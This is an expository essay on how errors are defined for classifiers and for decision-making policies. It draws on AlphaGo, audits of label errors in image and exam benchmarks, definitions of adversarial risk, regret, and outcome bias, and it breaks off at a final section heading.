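# What it means for a learned model to be wrong: errors of classification and errors of action

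## Labels, actions and the standard they are judged by

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples, so that no programmer has to write out its rules. Most models do one of two jobs. A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels, such as species of mushroom. A policy maps a situation to an action, such as a move in a board game or a motion of a robot arm. People describe the failures of both in the same words, such as "made a mistake", "guessed badly" or "chose the wrong one", but the words may not mean the same thing in both cases. This matters in practice because engineers now make classifiers and policies from the same parts and often build one into the other.

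### From scores to an output

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long arithmetic formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes the simplest design. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In a network that picks among options, the last layer produces one number, called a score, for each option.

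Scores can be of any size, so it is common to pass them through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose a network with two options, "edible" and "poisonous", computes scores of 2.2 and 0 for a photograph. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, the probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1.

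A selection rule has to turn these two probabilities into one output. Choosing the most probable label gives "edible" every time. Sampling, which means drawing a label at random in proportion to its probability, gives "edible" nine times in ten and "poisonous" one time in ten. The rule is not part of the model's weights, so whoever deploys the model can change the rule without retraining.

### One network, two jobs

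Everything so far applies whether the options are labels or actions. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, is a clear example. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) began with an ordinary classification problem. They took 30 million positions from an online Go server, treated each board as a 19 × 19 image, and used the human expert's move as the label. They then trained a 13-layer network, of a type that was then leading in image recognition, to give a softmax probability to every legal move. On positions not used in training, it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time.

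They then built another network, identical in structure, copied the weights of the expert-trained network into it, and trained it further on games against earlier versions of itself. The target this time was winning. The two training rules are almost the same formula. In the classification stage, each update pushes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{\partial \log p(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

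where $s$ is the position, $a$ is the move the human played and $\sigma$ stands for the weights. This makes the human's move more probable. In the self-play stage the update has the same form, except that $a$ is now a move the network itself had sampled, and a factor $z$ multiplies the whole expression: +1 if the game ended in a win and −1 if it ended in a loss. A win therefore raises the probability of every move the winner made, blunders included, and a loss lowers the probability of every move the loser made. Nobody supplies the correct move at any point. The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the expert-trained one.

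The expert-trained network also played Go in those games. The same weights are a classifier when someone checks their output against a record of expert moves, and a policy when someone plays it as a move on the board.

Robotics has since taken the same approach. Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-0*, took an off-the-shelf vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text, and trained it to write a robot's next movements as whole numbers, for example between 0 and 1000, without changing its architecture. Such a model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, selecting each from a fixed vocabulary, so the training was ordinary classification with the ordinary classification loss. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) goes further by training a single output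 layer on both robot movements, written as strings of digits, and vision-language data that contain no actions.

A model that chooses actions can use the same machinery as a classifier, but it need not. *ICI-VLA* (2026) divides robot models of this family into three groups, and the models in one group generate continuous movements with a separate decoder, so they have no list of options to score. Even the system of Goyal and colleagues differs from a classifier at the last step. At each moment it predicts several movements ahead, which produces several predictions for the same moment, and it averages them. Arm positions can be meaningfully averaged, unlike mushroom species. Removing the averaging lowered success on a simulated benchmark by 2 percentage points, even though averaging happens only when the robot runs and does not change the model's weights.

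### What training lowers and what evaluation counts

A classifier's vocabulary is short. The label is the category that belongs to an input, and the ground truth is whatever label an evaluation treats as correct, whoever or whatever supplied it. The loss is the number charged for one output, given the right answer. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. For the photograph above, the loss is about 0.11 if the mushroom is edible and about 2.3 if it is poisonous. Risk is the average loss over all the inputs the model will meet. Nobody can compute it, since most of those inputs lie in the future, so training lowers a stand-in, the average over the $N$ labelled examples at hand:

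$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

In this formula $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ is the loss.

For a policy, the state is the situation as far as it bears on what happens next, and the action is what the policy outputs in that state. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the total reward collected over a run. An agent is a system that runs a policy repeatedly, with each action affecting what it meets next. Büyüktahtakın writes the aim in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected total:

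$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c_T\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, which depends on the state and action at that step, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that can make later costs count for less.

The $\pi$ under the expectation sign means that the policy's average is taken over states that depend on its own earlier actions, whereas the classifier's inputs stay the same whatever it outputs. The policy's feedback is also less detailed. Each of AlphaGo's 30 million expert positions had its own label, but in self-play the reward was zero until the end of the game, so all of one player's moves shared a single +1 or −1.

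In both settings, training often improves a different quantity from the one people use to judge the result. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves every label the same, so accuracy, the share of correct labels, can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight. Training can instead lower cross-entropy, which responds to every change. Goyal and colleagues lowered cross-entropy on strings of digits, then reported that the robot completed its task 94.7% of the time across the simulated benchmark. A digit that counts as wrong under the training loss can be harmless to the task if it shifts the arm only slightly.

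The choice of score can also change which model looks better. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) compiles about 350,000 expert-labelled observations of fungi, mostly from Denmark, and reports accuracy and macro-averaged F1 for a range of image classifiers trained on them. A species' F1 score combines how many of its specimens the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species. The macro average counts every species equally, however rare. On a smaller version of the data set, the ViT-Base architecture had higher accuracy than ConvNeXt-Base (68.0% against 66.9%) but lower macro-averaged F1 (39.9 against 41.0). The margins are small and a repeat run might well reverse them, but the order can change between scores when one model does better on common species and worse on rare ones.

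In AlphaGo, the self-play network was a much stronger player on its own than the expert-trained network. But the expert-trained network gave better results inside the full program, which explores many possible continuations before each move. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because human moves give the search a varied set of promising options to explore, while training to win concentrates on a single best move.

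### Wrong compared with what

Barring broken chips and corrupted files, a network correctly carries out the arithmetic set by its weights, whether the label it produces is right or wrong. We judge an output wrong by comparing it with something outside the network, such as a label, the result of a game, or a loss. If that standard changes, the same output can be judged differently.

In an informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search predicted a line of play that included his next reply, but he played a different move. The predicted reply was wrong as a forecast, though Fan Hui said in his commentary after the game that he preferred it to the move he had made.

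Standards have authors, too. The fungus data set of Picek and colleagues marks every species as poisonous or not, and the compilers put non-edible species in the poisonous group, on the grounds that these can also cause serious health problems. For a species that is merely inedible, the output "poisonous" counts as correct on their benchmark, and a toxicologist might count it as an error. (Which standard has the best claim is a separate dispute, and a later section takes it up.)

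Even when an error can be traced to particular weights in a network, it counts as an error only relative to the network's task. Suppose a mushroom classifier relies on the leaf litter in the background, and an engineer finds the weights responsible. This fault is real and worth finding, but it is a fault only because the classifier was meant to identify the mushroom. If the task had been to identify the type of woodland, the same weights would be appropriate.

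### One mushroom, two answers

For the photograph with the scores of 2.2 and 0, the network gives a probability of 0.1 that the mushroom is poisonous. If that probability is accurate, "edible" is nine times as likely to be right as "poisonous".

Suppose that a forager must either keep or discard the mushroom. On a scale that weighs illness against a lost meal, keeping a poisonous mushroom is a loss of 99 and discarding an edible one is a loss of 1. Keeping an edible mushroom or discarding a poisonous one involves no loss.

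| Action | Cost if edible (probability 0.9) | Cost if poisonous (probability 0.1) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 99 | 9.9 |
| Discard | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The average penalty for keeping the mushroom is eleven times the average penalty for discarding it. The best action is therefore to discard it, even though the best label is "edible". These penalties are invented but plausible. One of the scoring rules that Picek and colleagues define gives a penalty of 100 for mistaking a poisonous species for a harmless one and 1 for the reverse.

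The two answers do not contradict each other. Both use the same probability of 0.1, but one picks the label with the highest probability and the other picks the action with the lowest average cost. (A later section covers how unequal the costs must be for the answers to differ.) If ten of a hundred such mushrooms were poisonous, the label "edible" would be right 90 times. A forager who followed the label and kept them all would incur a cost of 990. One who discarded them all would incur a cost of 90, for the 90 edible mushrooms thrown away. Anyone who read each discard as a claim that the mushroom was poisonous would have to call the second forager wrong nine times out of ten. Büyüktahtakın uses a phrase from operations research, the study of how to make decisions well, to make the general point that prediction error and decision error are not the same.

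When a model labels a single mushroom edible and the forager throws it out, one of the two decisions will look like a mistake afterwards, even though each was the best available by its own standard. If the mushroom turns out to be edible, the forager wasted a meal, and if it turns out to be poisonous, the label was wrong.

What makes a label wrong? What makes an action wrong, if a good action can have a bad outcome and vice versa? Which everyday words for describing error, such as "misclassifying", "guessing" and "choosing", keep the same meaning when applied to actions instead of labels?

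## What makes a label wrong

The simplest way to score a classifier is to count its mistakes. The zero-one loss is 1 when the model's label differs from the ground truth and 0 when the two match, however confident the model was and however bad the mistake. A model's risk under this loss is its misclassification rate. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, write it as a probability:

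$$\text{Risk}(h, c) = \Pr_{x \leftarrow D}\big[h(x) \neq c(x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ is the distribution of inputs, and $c$ gives the true label of each input. The formula assumes that every input has exactly one true label, and computing the rate requires knowing that label, but neither condition always holds.

### Error that no classifier can avoid

Suppose a photograph shows a mushroom from above, and the feature that would identify its species is on the underside. Of the informed annotators who look at it, 60% call it species A and 40% call it species B. If the test label comes from one of these annotators picked at random, a classifier that always answers A is wrong 40% of the time on photographs like this one, which is the lowest error rate possible. A classifier that always answers B is wrong 60% of the time, and one that samples its answers in the same 60 to 40 proportion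 is wrong 48% of the time.

For two labels, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, define the Bayes optimal classifier as the one that gives each input whichever label has a probability above one half. Its misclassification rate is the Bayes error, the lowest rate that any classifier could reach from the information in the input:

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\big]$$

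The error rate of any other classifier $f$ is then the Bayes error plus an excess. If $f^*$ is the Bayes optimal classifier and the labels are 1 and −1,

$$R(f) = R^* + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\big|2P(y=1 \mid x) - 1\big| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq f^*(x)\}\Big]$$

The last factor is 1 where $f$ differs from the best label and 0 elsewhere. The factor before it is how much choosing the other label raises the probability of error. For the photograph that annotators split 60 to 40, the increase is 0.2, the gap between 60% and 40%. For a photograph they split 99 to 1, it is 0.98. If annotators split 60 to 40 on half of a test set and agree on the other half, the Bayes error is 20%, so better training could lower a model's 25% error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

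The Bayes error depends on the input and on how the labels are produced, so it is not a property of the mushroom itself. Adding information to the input, such as a second photograph of the underside, lowers it. Changing the labeling procedure can lower it too. If three annotators vote independently and the majority decides, the label is A about 65% of the time, so the unavoidable error drops to about 35%. With 51 annotators it drops to about 7%, because the majority vote nearly always gives the same label, even though the photograph is as ambiguous as before.

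Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so researchers estimate them from votes. VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, has ten human answers to each question and treats the most common one as official. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, took 50,000 of these questions and found that fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer in 19% of them. Among the questions that six vision-language models all failed, the share was 66%. That is evidence of disagreement, which doesn't prove that the official answers are wrong, but a scorer that accepts only the official answer can't tell the difference. (Whether a model should answer such questions at all is a matter for a later section.)

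### What each score records

Accuracy counts every mismatch with the answer key equally. In a set of 100 mushrooms, 90 are edible and 10 are poisonous. Model A labels them all edible. Model B finds 8 of the 10 poisonous ones but also labels 8 edible ones poisonous. Both models are 90% accurate.

| True category | Model A: "edible" | Model A: "poisonous" | Model B: "edible" | Model B: "poisonous" |
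|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible (90) | 90 | 0 | 82 | 8 |
| Poisonous (10) | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A table like this, with true categories in the rows and the model's labels in the columns, is called a confusion matrix. It shows that Model A has learned nothing useful. But it leaves out which mushrooms the model mislabeled and its confidence in those labels, so we can't tell whether Model B's two dangerous mistakes came from blurred photographs or clear ones. The matrix also becomes unwieldy when there are many categories. With 1,000 categories it has a million cells, and a test set of 50,000 images leaves at least 95% of them empty.

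Measures of mistake severity summarise those cells by giving each mistake a size, often the distance between the two categories in a family tree. Confusing two species of the same genus is then a smaller mistake than confusing a mushroom with a dog. The size depends on who made the tree and for what purpose. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom both belong to the genus *Amanita*, so confusing them is a minor mistake on a botanical tree. Average severity can also fall while a model gets worse. If a model that makes 10 mistakes of size 3 starts making 20 more of size 1, its average drops from 3 to about 1.7.

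All of these scores take the key as given.

### Wrong labels in image benchmarks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy on its 50,000 validation images is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). The labels date from 2012. Each label is typically the search query that found the photograph, even if the photograph also shows other things.

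People have known for years that such labels contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten test sets and showed that wrong labels can change how models rank. Northcutt had also worked on a method that flags an example as possibly mislabeled when a trained model predicts a different label.

Volkov and colleagues went further and relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. They trained seven annotators in-house, gave them related categories in groups, and had them study and redefine each category before labelling any image. The annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight, with suggestions from image models shown on screen.

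They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 2,763 show a single category that differs from the label, and 1,387 show several categories that all differ from it. The remaining 1,886 show none of the 1,000 categories, so every possible output is false, but one is still scored as correct under the original labels. A third of all images show more than one category. For example, one photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, but "desk" was scored as an error under the original labels.

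Annotators can correct some labels by finding out a fact. The old key labeled one snake a Saharan horned viper. Volkov and colleagues changed the label to sidewinder, a species that looks nearly identical to a non-expert, and confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. In other cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, the answer depends on how someone defines the category, not on a fact annotators could find. The team added a special mark for toys, drawings and other imitations so that annotators would treat them consistently.

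Their new labels are not final either. Guo counts 15.7% of the original labels as wrong under an earlier relabelling of the same images, in which people accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, and 11.1% as wrong under the new one. (His figure for the new relabelling is below 12% partly because he excludes images that the annotators were unsure about.) The two relabellings agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

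Revising the labels raises some models' scores more than others. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, had an accuracy of 91.3% under the original labels and 91.4% under the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Part of such a rise is automatic, since the new labels accept any category present in the image. But on the 2,763 images with a single category and a wrong original label, GPT-5.4 gave the correct category 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Although EVA-02 had the higher overall accuracy, it did worse on these images, probably because it had learned the original labellers' habits along with the categories.

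The same problem is starker in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model's score measures its agreement with the people or rules that produced the labels, so if the test set is typical, a model that always gave the correct category would score about 89.5%. A model with the reported score of 98.8% disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of documents, so it must be reproducing nearly nine tenths of the wrong ones.

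### Hard cases and bad labels look alike

Once models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that models still fail on. Every model may fail on an image because it is hard or because its label is wrong. To measure how often each happens, Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and checked their common failures against the new labels. All 66 failed on 1,892 images. Of those on which the annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several categories. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single category, which is the kind of image researchers want for a harder benchmark.

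The enrichment follows from simple proportions. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that survive the filter and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive it, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images were marked as errors for all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Any filter that selects wrongly labelled images at a higher rate than correctly labelled ones will concentrate bad labels, and a stricter filter will usually collect a higher proportion of them. ImageNet-A, a published benchmark built with such a filter, is one exception. Its builders had people select clear images after filtering, and Guo's small blind audit found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself.

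Wrong labels also cause some mistakes to be counted as correct answers. Guo rescored his best model on the part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark that comes from ImageNet, accepting only the categories that annotators had found in each image. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became correct. Of those previously marked correct, 13% became wrong because they had matched categories that weren't in the image. These changes nearly cancelled out, and accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Many answers can therefore be scored wrongly in both directions with little effect on overall accuracy.

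Whether wrong labels matter depends on what someone uses the score for. A few percent of wrong labels hardly affects a comparison between a model at 60% and one at 90%, but it can determine the order of the leading systems once they are within a point of each other. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes this point about programs that work out which meaning of a word a text uses.

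### When the "model error" belongs to the key

Exam questions for language models have no fixed list of labels, but scorers still usually mark each answer as either matching the reference or not. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine apparent errors on six physics benchmarks and sort them by cause. They called something a model error only if the question had a definite answer, the reference solution was correct, and the model's answer was not equivalent to it. They called it a benchmark error if the question or the reference was defective, and attributed it to the grader if both were sound and the model was right.

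One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. Another question asked for an energy but didn't state a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol made a genuine error on a question that asked for the sum of three factors. It correctly worked out the factors as 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead in all four attempts.

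Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of questions written by experts. The physicists examined the 98 physics questions from it that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and attributed 86 of the failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Those proportions don't apply to the model's errors in general, because questions that a strong model always fails are more likely to have wrong answer keys, as with Guo's images.

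The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy on this exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 defective questions, which cut the total from 202 to 116. The model averaged about 96 accepted answers per attempt before the removal and about 91 after it. Nearly all of the rise therefore comes from the smaller total, so it is only as sound as the physicists' judgement about which questions to drop. Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, is more convincing because they kept almost all of the questions, repairing 29 and dropping one. The same model's accuracy there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, though the repairs also depended on judgement.

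The share of apparent errors that are the grader's fault varies widely between benchmarks. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined answers that official scorers had rejected on several benchmarks of questions about images. On ST-VQA, 28% to 48% of a model's errors, depending on the model, were acceptable answers that were worded differently, compared with 0 to 4% on a benchmark of questions about charts.

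Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so some auditors use the pattern of results to find questions that may be mislabelled. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Of the items that Land's indicator flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Land traced the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older data sets, and questions with no single defensible answer. One model's answers matched the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land takes this as a sign that the model may have been trained on the answers or tuned too closely to the benchmark.

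Labels can be wrong even when experts write them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, and *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a checked and revised version of the exam.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains with funding from OpenAI, had a similar correction. Mathematicians wrote the problems and reviewed every one, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. When Epoch ordered second reviews of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. On 11 May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch followed this with a human review and released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath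 Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, which left 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. An earlier case shows what such an error can look like. A reader noticed that the benchmark's first public example made no sense as stated, and its author confirmed in a reply to the online post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that it contained a nonsensical formula.

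The estimate may have risen from 5% to 42% because Epoch's reviews counted different things as errors. It is also likely that people reading through a hard solution miss slips that become obvious when a strong model keeps arriving at a different answer. If so, an answer key is most likely to be corrected once models are good enough that their disagreement with it suggests a mistake, and low scores from before then are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seemed.

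Audits that start from failures find correct answers that the key rejected, but they miss wrong answers that matched a wrong key. Such matches are probably rare on exams with open answers. The document benchmark shows that they can be the norm for a classifier trained on labels with the same faults as the test labels.

### When someone alters the input

It is harder to say what makes a label wrong when someone has changed the input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a faint adjustment to the pixels of a photograph, designed to make a classifier fail. Diochnos and colleagues noticed that researchers were using three different definitions of failure. Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered input, and, as before, $h$ is the classifier and $c$ is the truth.

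- *Prediction change*: the model's label is no longer what it was, $h(x') \neq h(x)$.
- *Corrupted instance*: the model's label differs from the true label of the original input, $h(x') \neq c(x)$.
- *Error region*: the model's label differs from the true label of the altered input, $h(x') \neq c(x')$.

Suppose a model labels numbers, and the correct label is "positive" for every number from 0 upward. If the model outputs "positive" only from 0.1 upward, it is wrong for numbers that are at least 0 but less than 0.1, and right for all others.

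| Start | Moved to | Model's label | True label | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | positive → negative | positive → positive | error | error | error |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | positive → negative | positive → negative | error | error | no error |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | negative → positive | positive → positive | error | no error | no error |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | negative → negative | negative → positive | no error | no error | error |

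The move from 0.15 to 0.05 is an error under every definition. The move from 0.15 to −0.05 changes the true label, and the model's new label is correct, but the move is still an error under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. When the input moves from 0.05 to 0.12, the model's label goes from incorrect to correct, which is an error under the prediction-change definition. When the input moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the true label changes but the model's label does not, which is an error only under the error-region definition.

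The definitions agree if the model was right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions are reasonable for a clear photograph with a few faint changes to its pixels, but they don't hold in general. Diochnos and colleagues point out that a flawless classifier, one with $h = c$ everywhere, has no error region and so can't fail by the error-region definition, but the other two definitions can still count it as fragile because its label changes wherever the true label does. A classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction, so the prediction-change definition counts it as perfectly robust.

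The number of changes needed can also differ widely between definitions. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "positive" only if every bit on a certain list is 1, for inputs that are random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits, and the learned rule lists those 4 and 96 others. Changing the learned rule's output takes about 50 flips on average, since about half of its 100 bits are 0 in a random string and all of them must become 1. The learned rule therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change definition. But it is wrong whenever the true rule's 4 bits are 1 and at least one of the other 96 is 0, and by their formula, reaching such an input takes at most 5 flips on average.

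Suggala and colleagues object to the common definitions for a similar reason. A classifier should not lose credit for failing to repeat the old label once that label has become false. On their definition a change counts as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it, and if the model agreed with the reference to begin with. Earlier work had suggested that a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust. They prove that with a Bayes optimal reference, and no restriction on the form of the classifier, this trade-off disappears, because whatever minimises the two risks together is itself Bayes optimal. (Whether the patterns that adversarial changes exploit are real features of the data is a separate question, for a later section.)

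The error-region definition is the closest to the ordinary meaning of a wrong label, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default. But it requires $c(x')$, the true label of the altered input, and a data set has labels only for its original photographs. People can't label all the altered versions, because an attack can try many for each photograph, and training a model to resist attacks repeats that search many times. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say that the definition is typically not measurable for this reason, and they use the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the original label. That definition works as long as small changes to an input don't change its true label. Suggala and colleagues reproduce images in which a bounded change to the pixels does change the label a person would give. The corrupted-instance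 definition counts a model as wrong if it gives such an image its new, correct label.

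## What makes an action wrong

A classifier's test set gives the correct label for every input, but we rarely have a record of the correct action for every situation. To call an action wrong, we have to compare its consequences with those a different action would have had.

### Values, gaps and regret

The value of a state under a policy is the return that the policy collects on average from that state onward. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less,

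$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_1 = s\big]$$

The value of an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. A star marks the best possible policy. So $Q^*(s,a)$ is what the action is worth if every later action is optimal, and $V^*(s)$ is the largest such number among the available actions. The action gap is the shortfall:

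$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

The action gap is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Some papers use the term only for the difference in value between the best action and the second best. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses a related quantity, the advantage function, which equals the action gap with the sign reversed when it is computed from the optimal values.

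Regret applies the same idea to whole policies. It is the return lost relative to a comparison policy $\pi'$:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \pi') = V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1)$$

(The next section works out how the gaps of single actions add up over a run.)

Suppose three actions are available in a state, worth 10, 9.9 and 0, and the run ends after any one is taken. One policy always takes the second action. Another takes the first action 95% of the time and the third 5% of the time.

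| Policy | Misses the best action | Average return | Regret relative to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second action | 100% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| First action 95%, third action 5% | 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that never takes the best action is the better one. The other policy would have to cut its rate of taking the third action from 5% to 1% to perform equally well.

Counting mismatches works for classifiers under the zero-one loss because every mistake has the same penalty. A classification task is a one-step run with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. If annotators all agree on a photograph, every wrong label has a gap of 1, and the error rate equals the regret. If they split 60 to 40, the less popular label has a gap of 0.2, the same factor as in the formula for excess error. With actions, the gaps can be any size, depending on the rewards.

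### Ties, degrees and comparisons

Several actions can be equally right. If two routes to a shop are the same length, a scorer who recorded only one of them would mark the other as an error. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained networks to predict the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess program. They note that the highest possible accuracy is well under 100%, partly because the program's play is somewhat random and partly because many positions have several best moves. The ambiguous mushroom photograph also limited accuracy, but because it lacked a feature that would have settled the species. In chess, the input can include the whole board and still not determine which of two equally good moves the scorer recorded.

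Actions can also be more or less wrong. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that any suboptimal action can count as a mistake, but use a self-driving car to show that some mistakes matter more. While the car learns, its engineers can tolerate thousands of slightly poor choices of speed or lane, but they would never want it to repeat an action that made it hit the car in front. Counting suboptimal actions, an established way to score a learning agent, gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Regret gives the crash more weight, provided that the reward for it is low enough.

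Regret also depends on the comparison policy, so Cheng and colleagues include that policy in their formula. Always taking the second action has a regret of 0.1 relative to the best policy, but about −3.3 relative to a policy that picks among the three actions at random, which earns about 6.6 on average. Disagreeing with a comparison policy is an error only if that policy is right. Researchers who study human players often compare their moves with those of an engine that would beat any of them. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) instead uses an engine about as strong as the players, and reports that moves that deviate from the engine's can lead to better results.

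Judging actions against the best policy also has a drawback, because $Q^*$ assumes that every later action will be optimal. A steep shortcut may be the best route for an expert climber and a terrible one for a novice who will get stuck halfway. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) make this point in *Beyond Search-Imitation* about chess networks that choose a move in a single pass, without searching through possible continuations. Such networks usually learn by imitating a program that does search. The program's top move is only a rough guide to the move that wins most often for a player who can't search, so copying it perfectly might not be the best way for the network to play. For an agent that will keep its present weaknesses, $Q^\pi$ is more practical for deciding which action to take now.

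### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Values are averages, so one result can't show whether an action was right. The photographed mushroom has a 10% chance of being poisonous. Keeping it has an average penalty of 9.9, compared with 0.9 for discarding it, so keeping it has an action gap of 9. A forager who keeps it will eat safely nine times out of ten, but the decision is equally bad whether or not the mushroom turns out to be poisonous.

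If the mushroom was in fact edible, discarding it was wrong given the facts but right given the photograph. We can write both standards as gaps, where $I$ is the information the agent had and $r(a)$ is the reward that action $a$ would actually bring:

$$\Delta_{\text{info}}(a) = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[r(a') \mid I] - \mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid I]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{facts}}(a) = \max_{a'} r(a') - r(a)$$

For discarding, the gap given the information is 0. The gap given the facts is 1 if the mushroom is edible and 0 if it is poisonous, so it averages 0.9. No policy that sees only the photograph can lower that average, which makes it the counterpart of the Bayes error. An engineer can use the gap given the information to decide whether to retrain the policy, and the gap given the facts to decide whether to buy a better camera.

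People find it hard to separate these standards. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The patient recovered in some descriptions and died in others. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no evidence about whether the choice had been sensible. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but the students still rated the thinking as better when things turned out well. In the gambles, they also rated it as better when the rejected option would have paid badly.

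Outcomes are informative when the judge doesn't know the odds. If a surgeon claims a death rate of 8% and 30 of the next 100 patients die, the claim is probably false. A single death would be very weak evidence against it. Training on outcomes also relies on averaging over many cases. AlphaGo's self-play training gave all of the winner's moves the same credit. This worked because good moves turn up in won games more often than bad ones do, and the network played enough games for the difference to show.

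### The results nobody sees

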